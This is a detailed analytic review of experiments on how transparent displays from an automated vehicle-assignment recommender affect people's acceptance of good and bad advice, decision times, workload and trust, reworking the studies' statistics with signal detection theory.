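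Averaging the experiments makes it less likely that the 2024 result was a fluke. The researchers included their own disappointing experiments, and say such results should be published so that practitioners do not see only the successes. However, they decided to combine the studies after the new results surprised them, and six is a small number of experiments for estimating how much an effect varies.

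The average also cannot show how far the effect extends beyond this group's work, because the same team designed all six experiments around versions of one task, with much the same pair of displays. Such experiments can share a peculiarity, such as a recommender that makes only two kinds of error, and averaging the results will not remove its influence. Participants in the 2024 and 2025 experiments were students who had learned the task that day. Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were still improving when the sessions ended, and that experts might use the displays differently.

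The six experiments also do not show which part of the high display helps, because it adds labels, scores, outlines and calculations together. In the 2023 study by Gegoff and colleagues, the medium and high displays differed mainly in the calculations. Hits rose from 88% with the medium display to 94% with the high display, and correct rejections again showed no overall difference. This suggests that the calculations are useful in themselves. But that study defined a hit more strictly, so part of the six-point rise may reflect better judgements of whether the displayed information was accurate, rather than better choices of vehicle.

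A fuller display can also make judgements worse. In a closely related 2021 study by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, cited by Tatasciore and colleagues, people managed several unmanned vehicles. Greater transparency led them to reject incorrect advice less often and made them less sensitive to the difference between correct and incorrect advice.

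## Whether people catch the recommender's errors

Across the group's six experiments, the high-transparency display did not reliably change how often people rejected incorrect recommendations, even though it shows the calculations in which the recommender goes wrong. In the 2024 experiment, students who saw no confidence labels rejected 72% of incorrect recommendations with the low-transparency display and 73% with the high-transparency one. However, a review by van de Merwe and colleagues describes three studies by other researchers in which greater transparency led people to accept more correct proposals and reject more incorrect ones.

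### How much the flat rate rules out

Each student in the 2024 experiment judged 75 correct recommendations with each display but only 25 incorrect ones, so the hit rate is measured more precisely than the rate of correct rejections. Across all 131 students, hits rose by about five percentage points and correct rejections by about one. The published statistics imply a margin of error of roughly one point for the first figure and three for the second. The high display is therefore unlikely to have made students much better at rejecting bad advice. It could have made them slightly worse, or up to about four points better.

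Students also varied widely around the average. Correct rejection rates had a standard deviation of 20 to 22 points, compared with 7 to 9 for hit rates. With 25 incorrect recommendations per student, chance alone would produce a spread of about nine points, so most of the variation must reflect real differences between students. Some probably caught nearly every error and others about half.

The missions with bad advice are probably harder to solve by hand, so a correct rejection rate of 72% does not prove that students were deferring to the recommender. The recommender proposes the wrong vehicle only when it mishandles environmental factors that decide the answer. A student who overlooks the same factors will choose the same wrong vehicle, even without looking at the advice. On other missions, these factors may not affect which vehicle is better, so a student can overlook them and still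 be right.

### A study in which rejections fell

Results were worse in the 2021 study by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, where greater transparency lowered both correct rejections and sensitivity. Tatasciore and colleagues report that it also increased automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence.

The loss of sensitivity is the most worrying of these results, because greater willingness to agree would not by itself have lowered d′.

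Van de Merwe and colleagues, whose review cites this study, conclude that no experiment in their sample found a drop in decision accuracy. This conclusion and the later summary can both be true, because overall accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors. Suppose a recommender is right 75% of the time, and a fuller display changes a person's hit rate from 80% to 92% and their correct rejection rate from 75% to 50%. Overall accuracy rises from about 79% to 82%, but d′ falls from 1.52 to 1.41 and the person catches a third fewer errors.

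### What "bias towards agreeing" means

Tatasciore and colleagues describe the students in the 2024 experiment as more biased towards agreeing with the recommender when they used the high display, because c became more negative. But c would have become more negative even if the students had treated incorrect advice exactly as before. The formulas for d′ and c imply that:

$$\Delta d' = \Delta z(H) - \Delta z(F)$$

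$$\Delta c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\Delta z(H) + \Delta z(F)]$$

If the false-alarm rate F does not change, c must fall by half as much as d′ rises. Raising the hit rate from 85% to 91% while holding correct rejections at 72% moves c from −0.23 to −0.38. The researchers measured a change of about this size. Among students without labels, mean d′ rose by 0.39 and mean c fell by 0.17.

This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the average impressions of correct and incorrect advice. If correct advice looks sounder, the midpoint moves up, and a cut-off that stays in the same place counts as more lenient. The table shows this for the average rates in the 2024 experiment, with the average impression of incorrect advice set to zero for both displays.

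| Position, in standard deviations | Low display | High display |
|---|---|---|
| Average for incorrect advice | 0 | 0 |
| Average for correct advice (d′) | 1.62 | 1.95 |
| Midpoint | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Cut-off | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Cut-off minus midpoint (c), before rounding | −0.23 | −0.36 |

The cut-off for accepting advice hardly moved relative to incorrect advice. One interpretation is that the high display made correct advice look better, left incorrect advice as convincing as before, and did not change how sound advice had to look before students accepted it. In that case, students did not become more willing to agree in any ordinary sense.

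The other interpretation is that the display made incorrect advice look worse, but students lowered their standards by about the same amount. On this interpretation, they would have caught more errors if they had kept their old standards. The two rates fit both interpretations, because signal detection theory determines only the distances between the averages and the cut-off. Setting the average for incorrect advice to zero in both columns was a choice, and the numbers would fit equally well if that average and the cut-off had fallen by the same amount.

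The display may confirm good advice more effectively than it exposes bad advice because its graphs show only the storms the recommender has counted. Suppose a student overlooks a storm on vehicle 1's path. If the recommender has counted the storm, its symbol appears above vehicle 1's bar, and the student can correct the oversight. If the recommender has missed the storm too, no symbol appears to remind the student.

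If students lowered their standards, designers might be able to restore their caution with warnings or practice at finding errors. If the display mainly helps them confirm good advice, warnings may achieve less than a better display, perhaps one that also lists the factors the recommender left out.

### Data that could separate the two interpretations

Researchers could first separate the recommender's miscalculations from its missed factors. If the display works mainly as a reminder, it should help students catch the miscalculations more, because only the miscalculations leave the storm symbol on screen. If the display instead lowers students' standards in general, they should reject both kinds of error less often.

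The missions with harmless errors offer another test. On these missions, students who read the graphs closely should sometimes wrongly reject Plan A, more often than they would with the low display, which does not show the errors, while students who look only at the green outlines should accept it. The 2024 experiment had few such missions, so this test would need more of them or many students.

Recording what people looked at before they accepted the advice would also help. Gegoff and colleagues suggest using eye-tracking, or covering parts of the screen until the participant chooses to uncover them. Students who had lowered their standards would probably compare fewer symbols with the map before accepting advice. Asking students how sure they were of each decision would let researchers check whether impressions of good and bad advice have the same spread, as the formulas for d′ and c assume.

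### Removing the advice but keeping the information

If a recommendation discourages people from examining the display, they should examine it more closely when there is no recommendation. Gegoff and colleagues tested this in 2025 by randomly assigning 142 students to receive no extra information, the medium display or the high display. Every student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without, in an order that varied between students. On the missions without recommendations, the graphs still showed the system's calculated scores, including its errors.

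The researchers expected the information to be more useful without recommendations. The results leaned the other way.

| Share of missions with the right choice | No extra information | Medium or high display |
|---|---|---|
| Without recommendations | about 83% | 86% |
| With recommendations | about 85% | 91% |

The approximate figures follow from the paper's other averages. When students received recommendations, those with a display were significantly more accurate than those without one (d = 0.50). The difference was smaller and not significant when they received no recommendations.

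The paper concludes that the information improved choices only when advice accompanied it, but the evidence for "only" is weak. A direct test of whether the information helped more with advice than without it found no significant difference (p = 0.28). The information may have helped in both cases, but by too little to detect when there was no advice. The experiment does show that removing the advice made students less accurate. Across all three groups, they were right on 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without.

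After each choice, students judged whether the displayed information was accurate. They were right on 94% of missions without recommendations and 93% with them. Gegoff and colleagues take this small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04) as a sign that students processed the information more deeply without advice. But asking the question may have masked a larger effect, because it gave students a reason to check the graphs on every mission, with or without a recommendation.

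The high accuracy of these judgements is more informative than the small difference between them. About a third of the missions had an error in the graphs. Even if every wrong judgement came from overlooking an error, the students found nearly 80% of the errors. They had up to 60 seconds per mission and knew they would have to report on the information. The students in the 2024 experiment had 25 seconds and did not have to report on it. The comparison is loose, partly because the 80% includes harmless errors, but it suggests that people can find most errors when the task requires them to look.

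Overall accuracy does not show whether people catch more of the important errors without advice. Finding out requires comparing choices on the missions where the recommender was wrong with choices on the same missions without its advice. The 2025 experiment allows this comparison because some students saw each set of missions with recommendations and others saw it without them. On the missions with recommendations, the signal detection results resembled those of 2024. Students with a display had higher sensitivity and a stronger lean toward accepting than students without one.

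### Checking only when it seems worthwhile

Theories of supervisory monitoring hold that people look at information when they expect it to be worth the effort. Someone who checks every recommendation from a 75% reliable recommender makes four checks, on average, for each error there is to find. With a 90% reliable recommender, they make ten. A simple version of the theory predicts that a person will check when

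$$(1-r)\,q\,L > k$$

Here r is how likely the person thinks it is that the advice is right, q is the chance that a check would expose an error if there is one, L is the loss that catching the error would prevent, and k is the time and effort that checking takes.

The high display should encourage checking because it raises q and lowers k, but it could also raise r. A person who sees Plan A with green outlines on the most important capabilities may conclude that this particular recommendation is probably right, and so see less reason to compare the graphs with the map. The theory alone does not predict which effect will be larger.

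Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, directly measured how often people checked a recommender's advice. Participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions with help from an imperfect decision aid, and could pay to verify its advice with a calculator. When more money depended on a decision, they verified the advice more often and were more likely to reject it when it was wrong, as the theory predicts. Participants with the more transparent aid used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate.

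Loft and colleagues report no loss of accuracy from transparency, which suggests that it did not simply make people careless. The fuller display may have given people some of what they would otherwise have had to calculate. If so, they used it to save effort rather than to catch more errors.

The theory also fits a result from the 2023 study by Gegoff and colleagues, in which students with the high display rejected incorrect advice less often when it came from the more reliable recommender.

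### Using the advice as a shortcut

Automation bias suggests a less calculating process. People may treat the recommendation as a substitute for working out the answer, even when a check would be quick and worthwhile. A simple model gives an idea of how often this would have to happen. Suppose that a student accepts Plan A without looking on a share a of missions and solves the rest by hand, with a probability u of being right. The hit rate H and correct rejection rate R are then:

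$$H = a + (1-a)u$$

$$R = (1-a)u$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives a = H − R. For the low display in the 2024 experiment, a is 13% and u is 83%, close to the 84% the same students achieved in unaided practice. For the high display, a is 18% and u is 89%. If the model is right, the high display made students better at solving missions when they tried, but also led them to try less often.

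The model assumes that the missions with bad advice are no harder to solve by hand than the others. If they are harder, as the recommender's rules suggest, H would exceed R even for a student who never accepted advice blindly, so 13% and 18% are better read as upper limits than as estimates. Even these upper limits are too low for blind acceptance to have been the students' main strategy.

### Discounting evidence against the advice

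People might also examine the evidence but give too little weight to whatever contradicts the advice. Results from a simulated air traffic control task support this explanation. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues asked 24 people to judge whether pairs of aircraft would pass too close to each other. Each person made 2,400 decisions, with eight seconds for each. For half of the decisions, they had a decision aid that was right 90% of the time. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 89% to 94%. When the advice was incorrect, they were right only 73% of the time, less often than on matched decisions without advice.

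The researchers fitted an evidence-accumulation model to the choices and response times. In this model, each possible answer has a running total of evidence. The totals grow at different speeds as the person looks at the aircraft, and the person gives the answer whose total reaches a threshold first. Advice can add to the recommended answer's total, slow the growth of the other answer's total, or do both.

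Strickland and colleagues found that advice worked by slowing the running total of evidence for the answer it did not recommend. This offers some protection against blind acceptance, because the person must still take in some evidence from the aircraft before the total for the recommended answer can reach its threshold. When the advice is wrong, however, it slows the total for the right answer, so the person may give the wrong answer first even after beginning to notice the problem.

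The participants had a strong reason to be careful, because accepting incorrect advice counted nine times as much as rejecting correct advice in the formula for their bonus. They did not know the exact weights, but the instructions warned them that accepting incorrect advice would cost them substantially more.

*Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment with the same kind of task, comparing aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time. People used the less reliable aid mainly as an advisor. With the more reliable aid, the advice itself added to the evidence for the recommended answer, so people could answer with less input from the task. The UV recommenders of 2024 and 2025 were right 75% to 82.5% of the time, closer to the less reliable aid.

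Neither air traffic experiment varied transparency, so it is only an inference that the same process explains the UV results. When the recommender is wrong, the "poorer" labels on the better vehicle might make evidence for that vehicle build up even more slowly, but the graphs might also add evidence that the recommender has made a mistake. The two effects could cancel out, which would fit the flat correct rejection rate, but no one has fitted such a model to the UV displays. The difference between the tasks could also matter, because psychologists developed these models for quick choices like judging two moving aircraft in a few seconds, whereas a UV mission involves several steps of reading and arithmetic.

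The time people take to accept bad advice could help show whether they skip checking it or check it but discount the evidence against it. A student who accepts Plan A without looking should answer quickly, while one who works through the mission but discounts the contrary evidence should take about as long as usual. Tatasciore and colleagues calculated decision times only from correct decisions, which leaves out these cases. For now, rationed checking has the most direct support as an explanation for why people miss errors in this kind of task, because Loft and colleagues changed the stakes and found that the amount of checking changed too. People may also do both, rationing their checking and discounting some of the evidence they find.

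### What the uncaught errors cost

The value of the high display depends on which mistakes matter. For 100 missions with a 75% reliable recommender, the average rates of the students without labels give these numbers of mistakes:

$$\text{Low: } 75 \times 0.15 + 25 \times 0.28 = 11.25 + 7.00 = 18.25$$

$$\text{High: } 75 \times 0.09 + 25 \times 0.27 = 6.75 + 6.75 = 13.50$$

The first term in each line is good advice rejected, and the second is bad advice accepted. The high display reduces total mistakes by 26%, but it reduces acceptances of bad advice by less than 4%. Its benefit is smaller if accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice. The next table counts each rejection of good advice as one unit of loss.

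| Loss from accepting one piece of bad advice | Expected loss, low display | Expected loss, high display | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.25 | 13.50 | 26% |
| 10 | 81.25 | 74.25 | 9% |
| 100 | 711.25 | 681.75 | 4% |

Even the 9% is uncertain, because it depends heavily on the correct rejection rate, which is imprecise. At a ratio of ten to one, the benefit would disappear if the true rate with the high display were 70% instead of 73%, and would double if it were 76%.

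These figures also assume that people would behave as the students did, but they might be more cautious if accepting an error did so much harm. With average sensitivities of 1.62 and 1.95, signal detection theory gives a minimum expected loss of about 51 units for the low display and 41 for the high one at the same ten-to-one ratio. A sufficiently cautious person would therefore do much better with the low display than the students did with the high one, and switching to the high display would reduce that person's loss by a further 19%. However, that person would also reject about 47% of the good advice with the low display and 36% with the high one.

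## Response time, workload and stated trust

Students in the 2024 experiment made correct decisions about a second faster with the high-transparency display than with the low-transparency one, although the high-transparency display showed far more information. The extra information takes time to read, but it can save more time than it takes because students don't have to adjust and compare the vehicles' scores by hand, whether they check the displayed reasoning against the map or just accept it.

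### Decision times in three experiments

The table gives average times for correct decisions.

| Experiment | Time limit | No added information | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | 60 s | – | – | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | 25 s | – | 11.67 s | – | 10.68 s |
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2025 | 60 s | 14.2 s | – | 19.9 s | 15.7 s |

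The times are comparable only within a row. The 2024 times leave out decisions that ran past the 25-second limit, because those counted as errors and the averages exclude errors. The 2023 times cover both choosing a vehicle and judging whether the displayed information was accurate, while the 2025 times cover only the choice.

In the 2025 row, people took less time with the high display than with the medium one, even though the high display contains everything in the medium one and more. Compared with people who had no added information, those with the medium display took 5.7 seconds longer and those with the high display took 1.5 seconds longer. The 1.5-second difference is small enough to be due to chance. These figures average over missions with and without recommendations, but people were also clearly faster with the high display than with the medium one when there were recommendations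 (d = 0.76).

The group with no added information also had less to do after each choice, because they only watched a three-second countdown while the others had to report whether the graphs were accurate. Participants who expected that question had a reason to study the graphs before choosing. The students in the 2024 study were not asked it, which may be why the high display saved time in that study but did not save time in 2025 compared with having no display.

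Timing only correct decisions could mislead if the display changed the share of them that were acceptances. Accepting advice is probably quicker than overruling it, so a larger share of acceptances would lower the average time even if nobody worked faster. This can explain almost none of the 2024 result, because among students without confidence labels, acceptances made up about 78% of correct decisions with the low display and 79% with the high one.

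Those students' average time fell from 11.92 to 10.67 seconds (d = 0.42). In the group with labels, it fell from 11.44 to 10.70 seconds. The second drop was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the labels changed the display's effect.

The two later experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues gave mixed results on response time, as they did on accuracy. The first found no reliable difference. Its participants could use the map preview to do some of the work that the high display saves. In the second, students decided faster overall with the high display (d = 0.27). The displays did not differ in the first block, but the difference in the last block was larger (d = 0.66), with only about 29 users per display. When the researchers pooled their experiments, leaving out the one that varied the time limit, the high display led to faster correct decisions on average.

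### Why the medium display is slow

To check a score on the medium display, a person has to redo the recommender's sum. If the results differ, the person may have added incorrectly or misread the map, and can only find out by doing the sum again. The high display shows the recommender's adjustment, so the person can compare it with the map without adding anything.

Checking the medium display therefore means solving much of the mission by hand and then comparing the result with the graph, whereas a person without a graph only has to solve the mission. This would explain why the medium display was the slowest of the three conditions in 2025, and why people were faster when the display also showed the parts of the sum. People were faster with the high display than with the medium one by 4.5 seconds in 2023 and 4.2 seconds in 2025. In 2023 the high display also added green outlines, which could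 have sped people up without any checking. But the difference was nearly as large in the 2025 version, for which Gegoff and colleagues describe no outlines.

Another reason, Gegoff and colleagues suggest, is that the UV displays use icons and bar graphs, which people may take in more quickly than text. Some earlier studies of vehicle management found that fuller displays slowed people down or did not reduce their workload, and the displays in those studies typically explained the automation's reasoning in text. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on comparing studies that differed in many other ways. It also cannot explain why the high display did better than the medium one, since both use bar graphs. A direct test would give one group the factor symbols and another the same facts in sentences.

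### Clearer, or unchecked?

People might also be faster because they check the advice less often, but the average time doesn't show whether they do. If a mission took 13 seconds when a student checked the advice and 5 seconds when they accepted it without checking, the low-display average of 11.92 seconds would mean that students skipped the check on about 14% of missions. The high-display average of 10.67 seconds could mean that they skipped it on 29%. It could equally mean that they still skipped it on about 14% but took only 11.6 seconds when they did check.

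The students' choices make it unlikely that skipped checks doubled. Under the simple model of blind acceptance applied to them earlier, the share of missions on which they accepted Plan A without looking rose from 13% to 18%. If each skipped check saved 8 seconds, five more per 100 missions would lower the average by 0.4 seconds, about a third of the actual drop. The 8 seconds comes from invented times of 13 seconds with a check and 5 without, and the model assumes that missions with bad advice are no harder than the rest. The model also leaves out partial checks, such as glancing at the green outlines and comparing one symbol with the map when three are relevant.

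Students in a 2024 study became both faster and better at telling good advice from bad. The same happened in the last block of the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues. If participants had simply been checking the advice less, they should have become worse at this.

In the 2024 experiment, students with the high display decided faster when the recommender was labelled "highly confident" than when it was labelled "somewhat confident" (9.76 seconds versus 10.80), and they caught fewer of its errors. They may have been checking less carefully, since the label contained nothing about the calculation and so could not have made checking easier. Switching from the low to the high display also saved time, but students still rejected about the same share of bad advice.

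The best evidence that a clearer display speeds up checking comes from a 2025 study by Gegoff and colleagues. People with the high-transparency display judged whether the information was accurate as well as people with the medium-transparency one, and chose a vehicle about four seconds sooner. Everyone in that comparison had to make this judgement on every mission, so the result doesn't show whether people would check without being asked.

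Other results from the same study, however, are consistent with the advice leading people to spend less time on the graphs. People with a display took 18.9 seconds without a recommendation and 17.0 seconds with one, while the paper's averages imply that a recommendation saved people without a display almost no time. The test for a difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.09).

Loft and colleagues found that people used a calculator less when the aid was more transparent, which is more direct evidence of reduced checking. People with the less transparent aid also took longer over high-stakes decisions than low-stakes ones, and greater transparency eliminated that extra time. Loft and colleagues treat the reduced checking as a benefit, which is fair as long as accuracy is maintained, as it was in their experiment. However, paying to use a calculator is a different kind of check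 from glancing at a graph, and people might skip the first while still doing the second.

Eye tracking could separate the two explanations in the UV task. If the display makes checking easier, people should still look back and forth between the factors on the map and the symbols on the graph, but spend less time on each comparison. If they are checking less, they should make fewer comparisons, especially before accepting Plan A. Making people uncover parts of the screen to see them would yield similar data, but the extra effort might discourage checking. Neither method would show whether people understood what they looked at. Gegoff and colleagues raise this problem in the 2023 paper, which found that decisions were fastest when the high display came with the more reliable recommender.

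*When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) tracked the eyes of 72 people using a shopping assistant, some of whom saw a preview of each action and the reason for it. Those people paid more attention to the assistant's messages and, after it acted, looked sooner at the part of the screen where they could verify the result. However, they did not switch more often between the messages and the controls. Decision times alone would not have revealed this mixed result.

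The existing UV data could also help show whether students skip some checks entirely or do every check a little faster. Skipped checks should produce an extra cluster of very fast decisions with the high display, whereas faster checks should shift the whole distribution of decision times. The published papers report only averages and standard deviations across people, which cannot distinguish these patterns.

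### When time is short

A display that makes checking quicker should especially help someone in a hurry. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in their experiment with time limits of 25 and 12 seconds.

The shorter time limit made people less accurate and increased their workload. The high display, which gave fuller information, improved accuracy overall but did not protect people from the harm done by the shorter limit. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process the fuller information.

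Twelve seconds is a severe limit for this task. Students in the 2024 experiment averaged 10.68 seconds for correct decisions with the high display when they had 25 seconds, so many of their individual decisions must have taken longer than 12. Saving a second per mission would not make up for losing 13 seconds of available time. The high display may therefore still speed up checking, but the result counts against using it to compensate for deadlines that are too short. Tatasciore and colleagues likewise urge care with transparency where decisions are urgent, as in ship navigation, which van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues studied with 34 navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*.

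### Workload

Workload ratings mostly follow decision times. In 2024, students rated their workload from 1 to 10 after every mission, and the average was 4.52 with the low display and 4.24 with the high one. The reduction was reliable but small, at 0.16 standard deviations for students without labels and 0.20 for those with labels.

The 2023 and 2025 studies by Gegoff and colleagues used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that combines ratings of factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration into a score from 0 to 100. In 2023, the average score was 57.6 with the medium display and 53.0 with the high one. In 2025, it was 51.3 with no added information, 59.3 with the medium display and 52.9 with the high one. The medium display was again the most demanding as well as the slowest.

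Loft and colleagues found that transparency had no effect on workload, and neither the time-pressure experiment nor the group's 2023 experiment with a second task found an effect. The pooled analysis, however, shows lower workload with the high-transparency display than with the low-transparency one. A lower workload rating is consistent with both explanations of the faster decisions, because people use less effort whether they check the advice more easily or skip the check.

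### Trust and usability

After each block of the 2024 experiment, students rated their trust in the recommender on six items, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The average rose from 2.41 with the low display to 2.60 with the high display. As with decision time, the rise was significant among students without labels (2.29 to 2.58) but not among those with labels (2.52 to 2.62).

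Even the higher averages are below 3, the middle of the scale, so the students tended to disagree that the recommender deserved trust. Yet those without labels accepted about 71% of its recommendations with the low display and 75% with the high one. This is not necessarily inconsistent, because a person can reasonably follow advice that is right three times in four and still not call its source trustworthy.

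Other experiments found different effects on trust. In 2023, trust ratings did not differ between the medium and high displays, but they rose from 2.30 to 3.14 when the recommender was 90% reliable instead of 65%. In 2025, the average rating was 2.14 with the medium display and 2.57 with the high one. Trust was higher with the high display even in the block without recommendations. Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that, when recommendations were present, they cannot tell how much people were rating the advice and how much they were rating the displayed information. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the difference between the low and high displays was just short of significant (p = 0.051), but trust was higher with the high display in the pooled analysis.

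Higher trust is not evidence of better reliance. The recommender in the 2024 experiment was right on 75% of missions with either display, so greater accuracy can't explain the higher trust rating. No point on the five-point scale corresponds to being right 75% of the time, so we can't tell whether 2.60 was better calibrated than 2.41. A display that made people trust the recommender more and accept more of its errors would also raise the rating.

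The higher trust may even have resulted from better decisions rather than caused them. Students learned after every mission whether they had chosen correctly, and they were right more often with the high display. When they later filled in the questionnaire, they may have given the recommender some of the credit for their own success.

Usability ratings have a similar problem. On the System Usability Scale (0 to 100), the high display scored 61.1 against 57.6 for the low one in 2024. It scored 64.8 against 60.3 for the medium display in 2023, and 62.6 against 57.4 in 2025. Gegoff and colleagues note that scores between 50 and 70 correspond to "ok-to-good", so people found even the better display only marginally acceptable. In the 2023 study, people who rated the system as more usable also tended to trust it more, decide faster and report less workload. The trust questionnaire may therefore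 partly measure how pleasant the system was to use, which has little to do with whether its advice is correct.

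## Recommender reliability, confidence labels and feedback

The high-transparency display may help more when the recommender is unreliable. In the group's 2023 experiment, which varied reliability, the display stopped hits from falling when the recommender often made mistakes. But when the recommender rarely made mistakes, people with the high-transparency display caught no more of them than people with the medium one. The group has also tried labelling the recommender's confidence in each piece of advice and warning people whose trust was inappropriate, but neither made decisions more accurate.

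### A 65% and a 90% reliable recommender

Gegoff and colleagues randomly assigned 193 people to the medium or high display, and to a recommender that was 65% or 90% reliable. Each person kept the same display and recommender for all 120 missions. Participants were not told the exact reliability, but their training described the 65% recommender as "only reasonably reliable" and the 90% one as "highly reliable". Any difference between the two reliability groups could therefore come from these descriptions as well as from people's experience with the recommender.

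This study defines a hit more strictly than other UV experiments do, so its hit rates can be compared with each other but not with theirs.

| | 65% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, medium display | about 84% | about 92% |
| Hit rate, high display | about 93% | about 95% |
| Correct rejection rate, medium display | about 67% | 67% |
| Correct rejection rate, high display | 76% | 65% |

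The figures marked "about" are estimates that follow from the paper's averages and test statistics.

People using the medium display scored far fewer hits when the recommender was less reliable (d = 1.06), but reliability made no significant difference to hits with the high display. The difference between the displays was significant (p < 0.001). Gegoff and colleagues conclude that people who could see the calculations judged each piece of advice on its merits, not just on the recommender's record.

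A ceiling effect could explain part of this, because people who already score 93% have little room to improve when the recommender gets better. However, converting the estimated rates to z-scores, which stretches differences near 100%, still gives a rise of about 0.4 with the medium display and less than 0.2 with the high one.

The mix of missions could also have affected the results. The less reliable recommender presumably produced more missions with wrong information but right advice. People scored a hit on those only if they noticed the error, which is harder with the medium display, so hits could have fallen even if people had not become more suspicious of good advice. To check for such differences, Gegoff and colleagues repeated their main analyses on 90 missions that were identical for both recommenders and found the same effects, some of them stronger.

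It is less clear how much of the drop in hits came from disuse, because people could also lose a hit by accepting good advice but misjudging the information.

### Did the high display lead to misuse?

With the high display, people rejected 76% of incorrect advice from the less reliable recommender but 65% from the more reliable one. The researchers had predicted that the display would prevent this drop. They suggest that people checked the calculations less closely when the recommender had a good record, as expected-value accounts of checking predict. People also decided about three seconds faster with the more reliable recommender.

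The evidence for the drop is weak. The effect of reliability on correct rejections did not differ significantly between the two displays (p = 0.12). The researchers then tested each display separately and found a significant drop with the high display but not with the medium one. This does not establish that the displays differ, because one result can fall just inside the significance threshold and the other outside it. The reported p-value of 0.02 for the high display also matches a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. A conventional two-tailed test would give about 0.04.

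The correct rejection rate for the more reliable recommender is also based on very few errors. At 90% reliability, at most 12 of the 120 missions contained any error, and an error did not always make the advice wrong. Failing to reject one more piece of bad advice would therefore have lowered a person's rate by at least eight percentage points. Having so few errors makes the average less precise but does not bias it downward.

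People with the medium display caught about 67% of the bad advice from either recommender. People with the high display caught about the same share from the reliable recommender and nine percentage points more from the unreliable one. Another possible reading of the result is therefore that the high display helped people catch errors when errors were common, without making misuse worse when they were rare. Tatasciore and colleagues describe the study in roughly this way, but the 2023 paper does not test the nine-point difference, which would probably fall just short of significance.

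The reliable recommender made far fewer errors, so people could misuse it at a higher rate and still accept fewer wrong recommendations. If the same share of errors led to wrong advice with both recommenders, people using the high display accepted fewer than half as many wrong recommendations from the reliable one.

People trusted the more reliable recommender much more with both the medium display (d = 1.07) and the high display (d = 1.27), although the researchers had expected the high display to reduce the effect of low reliability. People using the high display accepted the less reliable recommender's good advice, but they did not rate that recommender as more trustworthy than the medium-display group did.

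### Other experiments that varied reliability

Few experiments have varied reliability and transparency together. Short (2026) reviews several of them in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*. Hussein and colleagues (2020) compared 70% and 90% reliable automation in a UV task. Transparency improved performance and trust, but its benefit did not depend on reliability. Wright and colleagues (2020) also found no interaction between reliability and transparency when people monitored a team of soldiers with help from automation that was 67% or 100% reliable. The 2023 result for hits therefore has little independent support so far.

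Short also ran two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, in which people used an automated snowfall forecast to decide whether to close a school. The forecast was 70% or 90% reliable, and some people also saw the raw data behind it. Short found "trends" suggesting that the raw data helped more when the forecast was less reliable. This fits the 2023 result, but the evidence is tentative.

The forecasts in the two experiments went wrong for different reasons. In one, the weather was hard to predict, so the raw data matched the forecast even when it was wrong. In the other, the algorithm had miscalculated, so people could spot the mistake in the raw data. A careful person can detect all of the UV recommender's errors from information already on screen. A fuller display might help much less when someone supervises a recommender whose reasoning is sound but whose predictions fail because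 the world is uncertain.

### Labelling the recommender's confidence

Unlike a recommender's overall reliability, a confidence label can identify which recommendations are more likely to be wrong. In the 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues showed 67 students advice labelled "somewhat confident" or "highly confident", which the training explained meant 60% and 90% confident. The labels were truthful, because the researchers assigned them so that exactly 60% of the "somewhat confident" advice and 90% of the "highly confident" advice was correct.

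| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations per block | 30 | 45 |
| Incorrect recommendations per block | 20 | 5 |
| Hit rate | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 74% | 64% |
| d′ | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| c | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Right overall | 81.8% | 88.3% |

The last row is calculated from the rates and the numbers of recommendations. The students clearly used the labels, since they were more willing to accept "highly confident" advice, whether it was right or wrong. But they were no better at telling right advice from wrong within either category.

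The researchers had expected the labels and the high display to work well together. A "somewhat confident" label might prompt students to study the calculations when an error was more likely, and the high display would make the error easier to find. The high display might also keep students from accepting "highly confident" advice too readily. The study detected neither effect. Changing the label from "somewhat" to "highly confident" lowered correct rejections from 74% to 62% with the low display and from 75% to 67% with the high display. The smaller drop with the high display could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

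Students took longer over "somewhat confident" advice, which suggests more checking, yet their sensitivity was not reliably higher. The extra time may have gone into overruling the recommender more often, or into checks that found little. (The paper's table of decision times seems to have two entries in each other's place. Swapping them back, as the paper's own averages require, gives 11.76 seconds for "somewhat confident" advice with the high display, instead of the 10.80 quoted earlier. The gap between the labels is then two seconds, not one.)

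### Why the labels did not improve accuracy overall

Each label appeared on half of the missions. Tatasciore and colleagues explain that students leaned toward accepting the advice on one half and were more cautious on the other, so their average behaviour was about the same as without labels.

But truthful labels should do better than break even. Leaning toward acceptance costs little when only five of 50 recommendations are wrong, and caution is more useful when 20 of 50 are wrong. Signal detection theory gives the response bias that produces the most correct decisions when both kinds of mistake are equally harmful:

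$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-r}{r}$$

Here r is the probability that the advice is right. For "somewhat confident" advice (r = 0.6, d′ = 1.87), the best c is about −0.22, and the students' average was −0.23. For "highly confident" advice (r = 0.9, d′ = 1.80), the best c is about −1.22, but the students' average was only −0.53.

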